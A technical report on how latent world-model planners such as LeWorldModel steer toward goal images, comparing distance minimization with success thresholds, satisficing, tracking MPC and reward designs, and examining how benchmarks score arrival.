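# Minimizing latent distance versus stopping at "close enough" in goal-conditioned control

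## How does a planner steer towards a goal image?

Goal-conditioned control is the problem of choosing actions that bring a system, such as a robot arm, into a specified state. The goal can be given as a list of coordinates, a sentence or a picture. With a picture, a user photographs the scene as it should look, for example with a cube on its mark, and a program called the planner has to find the motor commands that produce that scene. Several research groups now do this with a learned world model, a neural network that predicts the consequences of actions. The planner uses the model to predict the outcomes of many action sequences, then executes the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal picture.

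A planner that always chooses the available outcome closest to the goal image, a rule this report calls pure minimization, will execute its choice even if that outcome is far from the goal. The alternative is a success threshold, the largest distance that still counts as reaching the goal. With a threshold, a planner can stop searching early, report success, or reject a goal. How well that works depends on what the distance measures and when it becomes available to the planner.

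### Turning images into distances

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents a world model that is a convenient example because it is small (about 15 million parameters), its weights are public, and other researchers have since analyzed its planner in detail. The model has two components, an encoder and a predictor.

The encoder turns one camera frame of 224 by 224 pixels into a list of 192 numbers, called the frame's embedding or latent state. Latent distance is the distance between two embeddings. Comparing raw pixels would work poorly, because a shadow across the table changes many pixels, while moving a small cube five centimetres changes few.

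The predictor takes the embedding of the current frame (with a short history in some tasks) and an action, and estimates the embedding of the next frame. It is "action-conditioned" because a different action from the same frame gives a different forecast. Feeding the estimate back in as the next input extends the forecast by another frame, without the model having to generate an image. LeWorldModel uses every fifth frame, so each "action" given to the predictor is a block of five consecutive motor commands.

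Maes and colleagues trained both components on recordings of actions and camera frames, with no rewards or goals. Training penalizes the squared difference between the predicted embedding of the next frame and the embedding the encoder produces for it. This penalty alone allows a useless solution in which the encoder maps every image to the same vector, making prediction perfect and every latent distance zero. A second term therefore pushes the embeddings to follow a standard Gaussian distribution. If the match were exact, the squared distance between two unrelated images would be about 384 on average, twice the number of dimensions, which gives a rough scale for latent distances.

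Goals appear only at planning time. The encoder turns the goal image into a goal embedding *g*, the predictor carries the current embedding forward through a candidate sequence of actions to a final embedding *ẑ*, and the candidate's cost is

cost = ‖*ẑ* − *g*‖²

that is, subtract the two lists entry by entry, square each difference and add up the 192 results. Only the last predicted frame counts. Two candidates that end at the same embedding get the same cost, whatever happens on the way.

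*What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the recipe that other models in the family share. The encoder may be a large pretrained vision network, and the cost may be an L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) instead of a squared one, though the squared distance did better in the paper's comparisons. In either version, the distance is typically the only signal that guides the planner towards the goal (*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, 2026).

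### The cross-entropy method

LeWorldModel's planner plans five blocks ahead, or 25 motor commands. If each command has two components, as it would for a disk moving on a flat surface, a plan is a list of fifty numbers, and no computer can try all such lists. The cross-entropy method (CEM) instead guesses repeatedly, narrowing its guesses each time. With the released settings, it runs as follows.

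1. Start with a bell curve over action sequences, centred on zero and with a variance of one for every number in the plan.
2. Draw 300 sequences from it at random.
3. Run each sequence through the predictor, block after block, and compute the cost of the embedding at the end.
4. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, the "elites", and throw the other 270 away.
5. Move the centre of the bell curve to the average of the 30 elites and set its width to their spread.
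6. Go back to step 2. After 30 rounds, return the centre of the final bell curve as the plan.

One search thus scores 9,000 sequences and requires 45,000 single-block predictions, which LeWorldModel completes in under a second. As the elites become more alike, the sampling distribution narrows, so the late rounds explore only a small region around the sequences that scored well in the early rounds. Maes and colleagues caution that the method isn't guaranteed to find the best overall plan when the cost has several separate minima, and that it struggles as the number of action components grows. The returned plan is an average, so it may not match any sequence the model scored.

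One appendix of the LeWorldModel paper gives 30 rounds for all experiments, but another gives 30 for PushT (a task in which a disk pushes a T-shaped block into position) and 10 for the rest. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) and *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) both describe the released configuration as 300 samples, 30 rounds and 30 elites. The numbered steps above use these settings.

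Whichever figure one takes, the search ends on a fixed schedule, regardless of the plan's quality. The documentation of the planning library behind LeWorldModel, galilai-group's *Model-based planning solvers for action optimization*, lists the CEM solver's parameters: the number of samples, rounds and elites, an initial variance, a random seed and a few technical ones. None of them sets a cost at which to stop. To see the lowest cost of each round, a programmer has to attach an optional recorder.

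### Acting, looking and planning again

Forecasts get worse with length because each predicted embedding carries over errors from the one before. Singh measured this on a reproduction of LeWorldModel in TwoRoom, a task in which a dot must travel between two rooms through a door. Five blocks ahead, the prediction error was 9 per cent of the error from assuming that nothing had moved. Fifteen blocks ahead, it was 19 per cent. These forecasts are good, but they were made for action sequences taken from the recordings. A planner gives the predictor sequences it has selected for their low cost, which is a harder test.

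The planner usually replans as it goes, a procedure called model predictive control. It encodes the current camera frame, searches for a plan, executes the first part of it, then takes a new frame and searches again. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), this loop runs until the planner reaches the goal or exhausts its interaction budget, a cap on the number of motor commands per trial.

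In LeWorldModel's standard test, the planner executes all 25 commands of a plan before receiving a new observation. The budget is 50 commands, so a trial has at most two plans and one opportunity to correct a mistake. Singh also ran a longer protocol that places the goal 100 frames ahead and allows 150 commands, or six plans, but each plan still covers only 25 commands.

The method does well in its standard test. Liu and colleagues list mean success rates for LeWorldModel of 96 per cent on PushT, 87 per cent on TwoRoom, 86 per cent on Reacher (a two-joint arm) and 74 per cent on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. To make sure that each goal in that test is reachable, Maes and colleagues use a frame from the same recording as the start, 25 steps later. The success rates therefore don't measure how the planner handles unreachable goals.

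### Why the planner always has an answer

Any finite list of numbers has a smallest entry, so among 300 candidates there is always a best one, and there are always 30 elites. The full space of plans also has a best one. The cost varies continuously with the actions, and the actions lie in a closed and bounded range, so some plan always attains the minimum cost, whether that minimum is 0.01 or 300.

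CEM uses the costs only to rank the candidates, and the ranking does not change when every cost rises by the same amount. If a different goal image added 100 to the cost of every possible sequence, then with the same random draws, the same 30 elites would be selected in every round and the planner would return exactly the same plan.

Suppose a planner has three plans to choose from, and its world model predicts that they will end at latent distances of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.65 from the goal (invented numbers on an arbitrary scale). If the planner only minimizes distance, it runs the third plan, because 0.65 is the smallest. A planner that requires a distance of at most 0.30 runs none of them and needs a further instruction, such as to search longer, stand still, or hand the goal back to whoever set it.

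Refusing to run the third plan is not clearly the better choice, because a distance of 0.65 is not enough to determine whether the goal is impossible. The goal could instead be more than 25 commands away, with the plan a sensible first step towards it, which would be an ordinary situation in Singh's longer protocol.

The software interface doesn't make this distinction either. In *stable-worldmodel*, a platform that Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) built for such experiments, a solver gets costs from the world model and returns an optimized action sequence. The documented results don't include "no acceptable plan". One solver in the library accepts explicit constraints on a plan, but its documented example still returns the actions, along with a figure for how far they violate the constraints. Terver and colleagues note that the optimization generally comes with no theoretical guarantee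 that the plan is feasible, and that they keep the word "planning" mainly because everybody uses it.

### Predicted residual, observed residual and physical error

"Distance to the goal" can refer to three quantities, and a threshold on each is a different mechanism.

The predicted residual is the latent distance that the world model expects to remain after a plan. It is the cost in the formula above, and the numbers in the toy case are predicted residuals. The planner computes it before anything moves. Vesessook and Yang caution in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* that when a planner executes only the beginning of each plan before observing again, the predicted residual describes the end of the plan, which the controller never directly executes. LeWorldModel's default settings avoid this problem because the planner runs each plan to its end.

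The observed residual is the latent distance between the current camera frame and the goal image. It uses only the encoder, so the predictor's errors don't affect it. Tian and colleagues compared the predicted and observed residuals at the end of a plan by recomputing the planner's objective on the frame the simulator actually reached. They found cases in which further rounds of CEM kept lowering the predicted residual while the observed one stopped falling or rose.

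The physical error is the difference between the current state and the goal, measured in centimetres or degrees. Benchmarks use it to judge success. *Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) lists criteria for this. For example, the cube has to come within 4 centimetres of its target, and each joint of the Reacher arm within 0.05 radians. The simulator can check these criteria at every step because it has the positions of all objects and joints, but a robot with only a camera doesn't have that information.

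Suppose the planner in the toy case runs its third plan. The predicted residual was 0.65, the new camera frame gives an observed residual of 1.10, and the cube lies 7 centimetres from its mark. The gap between 0.65 and 1.10 is the predictor's error. How the observed residual relates to the 7 centimetres depends on what the encoder has retained of the scene. If the observed residual had been 0.20 with the cube still 7 centimetres away, a planner with a latent threshold of 0.30 would have wrongly recorded a success, which is called a false stop.

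According to *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026), minimizing latent distance makes sense only if a lower distance at the end of a plan implies a higher probability of reaching the goal. Hara and Suzuki state the requirement more concretely, saying that a candidate that satisfies the physical criterion must also have the smallest latent distance. Neither condition is guaranteed, and in Singh's longer protocol, 26 of the 37 failed runs finished farther from the goal than they had started.

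### Where a threshold can enter

A designer who wants to add a threshold to this loop can put it in at three points.

After each search round, the planner can compare the lowest predicted residual with the threshold and skip the remaining rounds if it is lower. This saves computation and changes the resulting plan, since CEM would otherwise have kept moving the centre of its bell curve.

After its usual search but before execution, the planner can compare the finished plan's predicted residual with the threshold and reject the plan if the residual is too large. This is the check used in the toy case, and the only one of the three that can prevent a bad first movement. It relies on the predictor as heavily as the search does, so it will accept a plan whose predicted residual is low only because of a prediction error.

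During execution, the planner can encode each new camera frame and compare the observed residual with the threshold. It can stop and declare arrival if the residual is low, or give up if the residual stays high after several plans. This check doesn't depend on the predictor, but it happens only after the arm has moved, and it still uses the encoder's output as a proxy for the physical error that the user cares about.

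## What is the difference between getting as close as possible and getting close enough?

A designer who adds a success threshold to a planner must also decide how the planner uses it. The planner could choose the plan most likely to end within the threshold, accept the first plan that appears to end within it, or keep minimizing distance and use the threshold only to check the result. These rules can lead to different plans from the same forecasts, and the choices differ most when the goal is out of reach.

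### Five rules

Let *d* be the distance to the goal when a plan ends, and let ε be the success threshold. The same plan can end at different distances, because a cube may slip or a forecast may be wrong. So each plan has an expected distance E[*d*] and a probability P(*d* ≤ ε) of ending within the threshold.

1. Pure minimization: choose the plan with the smallest E[*d*].
2. Probability rule: choose the plan with the largest P(*d* ≤ ε).
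3. Acceptance rule: take any plan for which P(*d* ≤ ε) is at least *p*, a required confidence such as 80 per cent.
4. Least-effort rule: among the plans that meet the same condition, choose the one that costs least in energy, time or risk.
5. Refusal rule: find the plan with the smallest E[*d*], and run it only if that distance is at most ε.

Pure minimization and the probability rule always return a plan. Acceptance, least effort and refusal can all end without one.

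Suppose a robot must push a cube to a mark, and its planner has found two plans (the numbers are invented). Plan A, a slow push, always leaves the cube 2 centimetres from the mark. Plan B, a quick push, leaves it 0.5 centimetres away with probability 0.6 and 10 centimetres away with probability 0.4. The expected distance is 2 centimetres for plan A and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.3 centimetres for plan B.

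| Rule | Choice with ε = 1 cm | Choice with ε = 2 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Pure minimization | A | A |
| Probability rule | B | A |
| Acceptance rule, 80% confidence | neither | A |
| Least-effort rule, 80% confidence | neither | A |
| Refusal rule | neither | A |

With a threshold of 1 centimetre, plan A can't succeed and plan B has a 60 per cent chance, so the probability rule picks B. Requiring 80 per cent confidence would exclude both plans. The refusal rule also returns no plan, because it checks only the plan with the smaller expected distance, which is plan A, and A's 2 centimetres is above the threshold. It would still return no plan if B succeeded nine times in ten, because the remaining failures would keep B's expected distance at 1.45 centimetres, which is also above the threshold.

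With a threshold of 2 centimetres, plan A is certain to succeed and every rule picks it. If the designer lowers the required confidence to 50 per cent, both plans qualify. The acceptance rule then returns whichever plan the search finds first, and the least-effort rule returns the one that requires less effort.

The probability rule is sensitive to the exact threshold. It selects plan B for any ε from 0.5 to just under 2, and plan A from 2 to just under 10, so moving ε from 1.9 to 2.0 reverses the choice. The rule also does not account for the size of a failure. If plan B's bad outcome left the cube 1,000 centimetres away instead of 10, the choice would be the same.

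The right rule depends on how bad misses of different sizes are. Pure minimization suits a task in which every extra centimetre is equally bad, while the probability rule suits a task like inserting a peg, which either goes into its hole or doesn't. Many tasks lie between these, and a designer can handle them by capping the distance, for example by counting every miss of more than 3 centimetres as 3. Plan B's expected loss then falls to 1.5, below plan A's 2, so minimization picks B. With a cap above 4.25 centimetres, it picks A. Squaring the distance, as LeWorldModel's cost function does, instead gives large misses more weight, making the expected loss 4 for plan A and 40.15 for plan B.

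LeWorldModel's planner can't make this comparison at all, because its predictor returns a single embedding for each plan. As far as the planner can tell, every plan then has a probability of either zero or one of ending within ε. There is a further problem in how such predictors learn. A network that minimizes squared error learns to predict the average of the outcomes it can't tell apart, and that average may lie closer to the goal than any of them. Take a plan that sends the cube 10 centimetres to the left of the mark half the time and 10 centimetres to the right the other half. Its average outcome is exactly on the mark. For an outcome *z* and a goal *g*,

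E‖*z* − *g*‖² = ‖E[*z*] − *g*‖² + E‖*z* − E[*z*]‖²

where the last term is the spread of the outcomes. A forecast of the average contains only the term before it. The plan above would have a predicted residual of zero and pass any threshold, although it never brings the cube closer than 10 centimetres.

### Simon's house seller

The idea of settling for a good enough option comes from the study of human decisions. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected to economic theories in which people work out the consequences of every option and take the best. He saw no evidence that people do this in situations of any complexity, and he proposed a simpler procedure that they might use instead.

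In this procedure, the decision-maker first decides which outcomes are satisfactory, then looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. This is the acceptance rule with a required confidence of 100 per cent. In Simon's example, a man selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. If the options come up one after another, the decision-maker takes the first that qualifies.

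Simon's two-valued scale rates $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory, though anyone would rather have $25,000. Simon answers that the seller may never face the two offers together, because he has to accept or reject each one before the next arrives. The scale can also be a fair approximation when each further dollar matters less than the one before. The first answer applies only weakly to the cross-entropy method, which can compare 300 candidates at once and loses nothing by taking the best. It applies more strongly to the decision whether to run another round of search, since the result of that round isn't known in advance.

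Stopping at "close enough" can save a great deal of computation. Simon estimated that there are about 10²⁴ legal variations of sixteen chess moves, eight by each player. By looking only for moves that led to clearly won positions, he cut the number to fewer than 100 in each of the two positions he tried.

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described "satisficing", in which a decision-maker forms an aspiration about how good an option should be and stops searching on finding one that meets it. When a problem is too hard to solve exactly, Simon argued, one can look for the best solution in a simplified world or a satisfactory solution in a more realistic one, and neither approach is better in general. A latent planner takes the first approach, because it searches thousands of action sequences for the best plan inside a model that is only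 roughly right.

Satisficing needs a standard, and an appendix to the 1955 paper derives one for the house seller. On any day, the lowest price he should accept is the average price he can expect if he rejects that day's offers and follows the best strategy afterward. If he can expect $15,000 on average by waiting, he should take any offer above that. To compute this price, he would need to know the probabilities of all future offers. Simon expected a real seller to start with a high acceptance price and adjust it as he saw the offers.

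There may be no satisfactory option. Simon describes two responses to a fruitless search, lowering the aspiration or looking for options outside the set considered so far. If a planner searches all its plans, finds none within ε, and keeps raising ε slightly until one qualifies, it will stop at the smallest ε that any plan can meet. It will then choose the same plan as pure minimization, and it will never reject every plan as not good enough.

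### When the goal is out of reach

Suppose the mark lies beyond a raised edge that the robot can't get the cube over, and the closest it can get the cube is 5 centimetres short. A robot that only minimizes distance will push the cube against the edge. That is a sensible compromise if the user benefits from having the cube nearer. Otherwise it is a waste of effort, or worse than a waste if the cube now blocks something.

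With a threshold of 1 centimetre, the probability rule gives every plan a probability of zero, so pushing the cube against the edge, leaving it alone and knocking it to the floor all tie. If the cross-entropy method scored plans only by success or failure, all 300 candidates would tie, the 30 elites would be chosen arbitrarily, and the centre of the bell curve would drift at random from round to round. The same thing would happen with a reachable goal if none of the first 300 samples reached it. This kind of planner therefore needs a distance to guide its search, even if it uses a threshold to make the final decision.

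A designer can soften the probability rule by using expected distance to break ties. In the two-plan example, neither plan can get within 0.3 centimetres of the goal, so with that threshold they tie and the rule selects plan A for its lower expected distance. With a threshold of 1 centimetre, the rule still selects plan B because it is more likely to end within the threshold.

The acceptance, least-effort and refusal rules return no plan when the goal is out of reach, so the designer has to supply a fallback, which may be to run the closest plan. The refusal rule also blocks some plans that would have worked.

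### Setpoints that a controller can't reach

Engineers face the same choice in model predictive control with known equations of motion, for example when they hold a chemical process at a temperature. The desired value, called the setpoint or reference, may lie outside what the equipment can achieve. Krupa, Köhler and colleagues (2024) explain in *Model predictive control for tracking using artificial references* that classical controllers commonly impose a terminal constraint, which requires the predicted trajectory to end in a specified region around the reference. If no permitted sequence of inputs gets there within the planning horizon, the optimization problem is infeasible, meaning it has no solution, and the controller has no new command to issue.

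A terminal constraint can fail in this way because the setpoint violates the system's limits, or only because the setpoint is too far away to reach within the horizon. The failure alone doesn't distinguish between these causes, and neither does a large predicted residual in a latent planner.

Limon, Alvarado and colleagues (2008), in *MPC for tracking piecewise constant references for constrained linear systems*, avoid the infeasibility with a second, artificial target that the controller chooses for itself. At each step it selects a sequence of inputs *u* together with a steady state *x*ₛ, a state in which the system can come to rest without breaking its limits, held there by a constant input *u*ₛ. If *x̂*ₛ is the user's target and *N* the horizon, the controller minimizes

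Σ (‖*x*(*i*) − *x*ₛ‖² + ‖*u*(*i*) − *u*ₛ‖²) + ‖*x*(*N*) − *x*ₛ‖² + ‖*x*ₛ − *x̂*ₛ‖²

where the sum runs over the steps before the last and each squared distance has its own weighting matrix. All but the last term pull the system towards the artificial target. The last term pulls the artificial target towards the user's. The constraints mention only the artificial target, so a bad request from the user can't make the problem infeasible.

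Limon and colleagues demonstrate this on a small simulated system whose output can follow targets between −4.95 and 4.95. They set the target to 4.95, then −5.5, then 2. The controller reaches 4.95 and 2, but for −5.5 it settles at the closest steady state it can hold, at the edge of the range.

Krupa and colleagues state two theorems that establish this behaviour for linear systems. The first is that a problem that is feasible at the start remains feasible whatever reference the user sets later. The second is that the system converges to the reachable setpoint with the lowest offset cost, which is the penalty on the gap between the artificial and the desired reference. The proof requires an accurate model and a convex offset cost with a single best reachable point. A planner that searches a learned latent space has neither guarantee.

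Which state is closest also depends on how errors are weighted. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) describes a controller that settles at the steady state with the smallest weighted sum of squared errors in state and input. With other weights, it may settle at a different state. An engineer chooses these weights. In a latent planner, the encoder determines how much a centimetre of cube displacement counts relative to a few degrees of arm rotation, without anyone having chosen that weighting.

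The shape of the offset cost matters when choosing between a hard constraint and a soft cost. A quadratic penalty is nearly flat close to zero, so the controller can hold its artificial target slightly away from a reachable setpoint, which reduces performance somewhat. According to Krupa and colleagues, this loss disappears if the penalty grows in proportion to the gap and is steep enough. The controller then performs like the classical one near a reachable setpoint and still compromises when the setpoint is unreachable.

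The second result comes from *Unreachable Setpoints in Model Predictive Control* (2008), which compares two ways of measuring the error. The usual method replaces the unreachable setpoint with a reachable target and penalizes distance from that target. The paper's controller penalizes distance from the original setpoint instead. The system still settles at the best steady state, but its response has a "fast/slow asymmetry", as the abstract puts it. The likely reason is that the system can pass through states nearer to the setpoint than any in which it can stay. Time spent in those states lowers the total penalty, so the best trajectory approaches the setpoint quickly and moves away slowly.

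Unlike all of these controllers, LeWorldModel's planner doesn't require the final state to be one where the system can rest. A plan can score well even if the arm is moving quickly past the goal.

A controller with an artificial target can also report a failure while holding the system at the closest point. Once the system has settled, the gap between the artificial target and the user's target directly estimates how far out of reach the request was, and the controller can report a failure if that gap exceeds ε. Before the system settles, the gap is less informative because it can be large for reachable targets too.

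### Rewards for getting closer and rewards for arriving

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximize reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, gives two standard rewards for reaching a goal *g* from a state *s*. The sparse reward is 1 if *s* accomplishes *g* and 0 otherwise. The dense reward is −*d*(φ(*s*), ψ(*g*)), where φ and ψ map the state and the goal into a common latent space. If both maps are LeWorldModel's encoder and *d* is the squared distance, the dense reward is the negative of LeWorldModel's planning cost.

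A sparse reward gives every failure the same score, which seriously handicaps a learner. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a row of *n* bits that the agent must match to a target row by flipping one bit at a time, with a reward of −1 for every step without a match. With more than 40 bits, a standard learner never receives any reward except −1, so it has nothing to learn from. A dense reward solves this toy problem, but the OpenAI team wanted a method that doesn't need one.

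Hindsight replay stores each failed attempt a second time, as if the state in which it ended had been the goal. The attempt counts as a success for that goal, so the agent learns how to reach it. A standard algorithm solved the task for up to 13 bits without this relabelling and up to 50 with it. The method somewhat resembles the artificial target in control, since both replace the requested goal with an attainable one, but hindsight replay does so only in training, after the attempt has ended.

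Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck, and pick up a box and place it. To succeed, the arm had to get the object within a fixed tolerance ε of a goal position. Agents with hindsight replay did better with the sparse reward than with dense ones. The authors suggest that a dense reward often only approximates what matters, which here was success or failure. The sparse reward worked poorly without hindsight replay, so the result doesn't favour sparse rewards by themselves.

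In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared three rewards on Reacher, the task with the two-joint arm. The "guiding" reward is minus the distance to the target when the fingertip is outside it and +1 when inside. The "contact" reward is +1 inside and 0 outside. The "minimum-time" reward is −1 at every step until the fingertip reaches the target almost at rest, which ends the episode. They trained 30 policies with each reward.

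Agents with the guiding reward learned fastest, and those with the minimum-time reward learned slowest and least evenly. After training, however, the minimum-time policies reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version and twice as fast on the hard one, and they stayed inside it longer. Even when Vasan and colleagues scored all policies by the guiding reward, the minimum-time policies did about as well on the easy version and better on the hard one.

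The threshold alone doesn't explain why policies trained on the minimum-time reward did better, because the contact reward also has a threshold and its policies did worse. The minimum-time reward also penalizes every step before arrival, which makes it the least-effort rule with effort measured in time. It requires the arm to nearly stop, too, which policies trained on the other rewards struggled to do.

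The minimum-time reward works only if the untrained agent hits the target by accident often enough. Vasan and colleagues aim for about ten hits in 20,000 steps. If the goal is unreachable, the agent never hits it, and every policy collects the same −1 per step. An agent with a dense reward would at least learn to wait at the nearest point it can reach.

A sparse reward still needs a distance, because something has to define "arrived". *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) defines success as being sufficiently close to the goal "in some unknown metric". *Leveraging Sequentiality in Reinforcement Learning from a Single Demonstration* (2022) calls the success distance a hyper-parameter that depends on the environment, meaning a number that the experimenter sets for each task. The same paper points out that the agent can go on to the next goal from some states within this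 distance but not from others. It is a separate question whether an agent trained with such a threshold stops trying to improve once it is inside.

### A fixed standard or a share of the best

All the thresholds so far are absolute: 1 centimetre, 80 per cent, $15,000. A relative threshold depends on what is attainable. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use one to define a competent agent. Their optimal agent maximizes the probability of achieving each goal, as the probability rule does. Their bounded agent only has to satisfy

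P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × (best attainable probability of success)

for every goal up to a certain complexity, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.2, the agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time on a goal where 90 per cent is attainable, and at least 4 per cent of the time where 5 per cent is. Richens and colleagues call δ a failure rate, but it measures the shortfall from the best. On the second goal, an agent that meets the standard may fail 96 times in 100.

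In the two-plan example with a threshold of 1 centimetre, the best possible probability of success is 0.6. The bounded agent has to reach 80 per cent of that, or 0.48, so plan B passes, while an absolute requirement of 80 per cent would reject it. If no plan can succeed, the relative requirement is zero and every plan meets it, including knocking the cube to the floor. An agent held to a relative standard therefore never has to refuse. Richens and colleagues largely avoid this case by assuming that every state of the environment can be reached from every other.

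An absolute threshold measures the result the user gets, while a relative one measures how well the agent did given what was possible. Applying both helps an engineer find the cause of a failure. If a planner misses the absolute threshold but meets the relative one, the goal was too hard. If it misses both, the problem is in the planner or its model.

Checking a relative standard is harder, though. A planner can tell whether a plan meets an absolute threshold by forecasting the outcome of that plan alone, which is where Simon's saving in computation comes from. But to tell whether the plan comes within 20 per cent of the best, it also has to know how good the best plan is, or at least a bound on that, and finding this out is the problem satisficing was supposed to avoid. This doesn't affect the argument of Richens and colleagues, because it never requires the agent to check its own score.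 They assume a bounded agent and prove that its policy contains enough information to reconstruct an approximate model of its environment.

In LeWorldModel's standard test, the two standards are nearly the same because every goal is known to be reachable, so the highest achievable probability of success is close to one. They differ for a new goal photograph, when it is unknown beforehand whether any plan can succeed.

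## How do current systems decide that they have arrived?

In most published tests of latent planners, the planner does not decide that it has arrived. It keeps choosing the plan with the lowest predicted residual until the trial ends, and the simulator determines whether the trial succeeded. A robot that works from a camera has to stop some other way, such as after a fixed number of steps or when a separate detector recognizes the goal.

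### The simulator's criteria

Du, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Prediction*, compared a new controller with seven other learned methods on four tasks. They counted a trial as a success only if the simulator reported success within the step budget, regardless of latent distance. *Fast-JEPA* (2026) also uses each task's native criterion, with goals 25 steps ahead and a cap of 50 steps. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Guided Contrastive Regularization for Latent World Models*, list the criteria in detail and add LIBERO-Object, a set of ten tasks in which a robot arm handles objects in a cluttered scene.

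| Task | The simulator reports success if |
|---|---|
| TwoRoom | the dot is less than 16 units from its goal, in an arena 224 units wide |
| Push-T | the combined position error of disk and block is under 20 units, on a board 512 units wide, and the block's angle is off by less than π/9 (20 degrees) |
| Reacher | every joint is within 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) of its goal angle |
| Cube | the cube is within 0.04 metres of its goal position |
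| LIBERO-Object | every movable object that matters to the task is within 0.05 metres of its goal position |

These thresholds come with the environments, in physical units, and the planner doesn't receive them. Its cost compares whole images, while some of the criteria concern only part of the scene. On Cube, the simulator's success check doesn't include the cube's orientation or the arm's pose. A trial can therefore succeed with the arm far from its position in the goal photograph, which may leave a large observed residual. A trial can also fail because the cube is 5 centimetres off, even if the arm's pose is exactly right.

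TwoRoom's success criterion uses straight-line distance to the goal and ignores the wall, so the dot can succeed from the wrong room if the goal is close to a thin wall. For LIBERO-Object, Chen and colleagues note that their criterion tests whether the objects match the sampled goal frame, not whether the robot completed the original task.

### Does passing through the goal count?

A trial could end as soon as the criterion is met, or the simulator could check only the final position. The difference matters for a planner with no stopping rule, because it may reach the goal and then leave it.

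Maes and colleagues write that stable-worldmodel's evaluation requires the agent to reach the goal within a fixed budget, and they report the time to goal for successful trials. They don't say outright that the first success ends a trial, but details in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) suggest that it does, at least for TwoRoom. The recorded TwoRoom episodes stopped early whenever the program that generated them reached its target. In Singh's own tests, one model's successes came after a median of 21 steps, although the planner executes 25 commands before it takes a new camera frame. At least half of those successes therefore occurred in the middle of a plan, before the planner had a new frame from which to detect them.

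A mistake that Singh later corrected suggests how generous such scoring can be. Singh first tested the released LeWorldModel weights with actions at the wrong scale, and the model underestimated how far each action would move the dot. The planner still scored 46 per cent. Its successes took a median of only 5 steps, and 22 of its 27 failures finished farther from the goal than they had started, as expected if the dot was overshooting. Some of the successes may have been overshoots that happened to cross the 16-unit circle, which a rule that checked only the final position would have rejected.

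After the correction, the same weights succeeded in 42 of 50 trials, and the mean final distance to the goal fell from 46 units to 25. That is surprisingly far for a success rate of 84 per cent. If all 42 successful runs ended inside the 16-unit circle, the eight failures must have ended at least (50 × 25 − 42 × 16) / 8 ≈ 72 units away on average. If the failures ended closer than that, some successful runs must have left the circle before the last measurement.

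Benchmarks of this kind give researchers little reason to teach a controller what to do on arrival. The new controller from Du and colleagues does not use a search. One network proposes an action from the current embedding and the goal embedding, the predictor advances the embedding, and the two alternate for five blocks. During training, the goal frame is always at least one block, or five motor commands, after the current frame. The network is therefore never trained on an example in which the current frame is already the goal and the right action is to stay put. The controller's overall success rate of 86.8 per cent, the highest in the comparison, does not measure whether it would stay put in that case.

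### Goals that are met before the robot moves

Some trials begin with the goal already achieved. On Cube, Chen and colleagues count these as successes, which they say follows LeWorldModel's original evaluation code. On LIBERO-Object, they discard these start-goal pairs and draw new ones until they have 50 valid trials.

Many Cube trials may begin with the goal already met. Du and colleagues tried random actions in their standard test, with the goal 25 steps ahead, and these succeeded in 44 per cent of trials on Cube, 24 per cent on TwoRoom, 10 per cent on Reacher and 2 per cent on Push-T. Random arm movements are unlikely to carry the cube to its target that often. More likely, in many 25-step stretches of the recordings the arm is approaching or leaving the cube, which stays within 4 centimetres of where it was.

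LeWorldModel scored 82 per cent on the same Cube test, and the controller from Du and colleagues scored 96 per cent. If we assume that any method would win the 44 per cent of trials that random actions won, LeWorldModel solved 68 per cent of the trials that required some skill and the controller from Du and colleagues solved 93 per cent. The gap between them grows from 14 points to 25. This correction is rough, since a few of the random successes were probably lucky shoves.

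The two ways of handling these trials also complicate comparisons between tasks. In tests by Chen and colleagues, LeWorldModel succeeded in 74 per cent of trials on Cube and 14 per cent on LIBERO-Object, and some of that difference may come from removing successes on LIBERO-Object where the goal was already met at the start. This doesn't explain the model's fall from 74 to 52 per cent on Cube when they gave each episode a random background, because both versions use the same success criterion and the same rule for goals met at the start.

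Trials in which the correct behaviour is to do nothing are useful for studying stopping. Counting them as successes before the planner acts gives full credit even to a planner that would have knocked the cube away.

### The same weights at 84 and 8 per cent

The choice of goals can affect a success rate more than the choice of model. Singh tested the released LeWorldModel weights twice on the same 50 TwoRoom episodes, with the same planner and 16-unit criterion. The first test used the standard settings, with goals 25 steps ahead and a limit of 50 steps. The second used the target the recording program had been heading for in each episode as the goal, with a limit of 150 steps.

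The planner reached 42 goals in the first test (84 per cent) and 4 in the second (8 per cent). Thirty-nine episodes succeeded only in the first test and one only in the second, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The second test allowed more steps, so the step budget can't explain the drop. These results come from a single training seed and one simple environment.

The obvious difference between the two sets of goals is their distance from the start, which averaged 46 units in the first and about 136 in the second. In the recordings, the dot typically moves 13.3 units per block of five commands, so a five-block plan covers roughly 67 units. That is enough for an average goal in the first test and about half of what the second requires. A budget of 150 steps allows some 400 units of travel, so the planner had enough time to reach the goals in the second test, but each plan was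 too short to cover the average distance. The dot may also have had to move away from the goal to get through the door, which pure minimization discourages when the door lies beyond the end of the plan.

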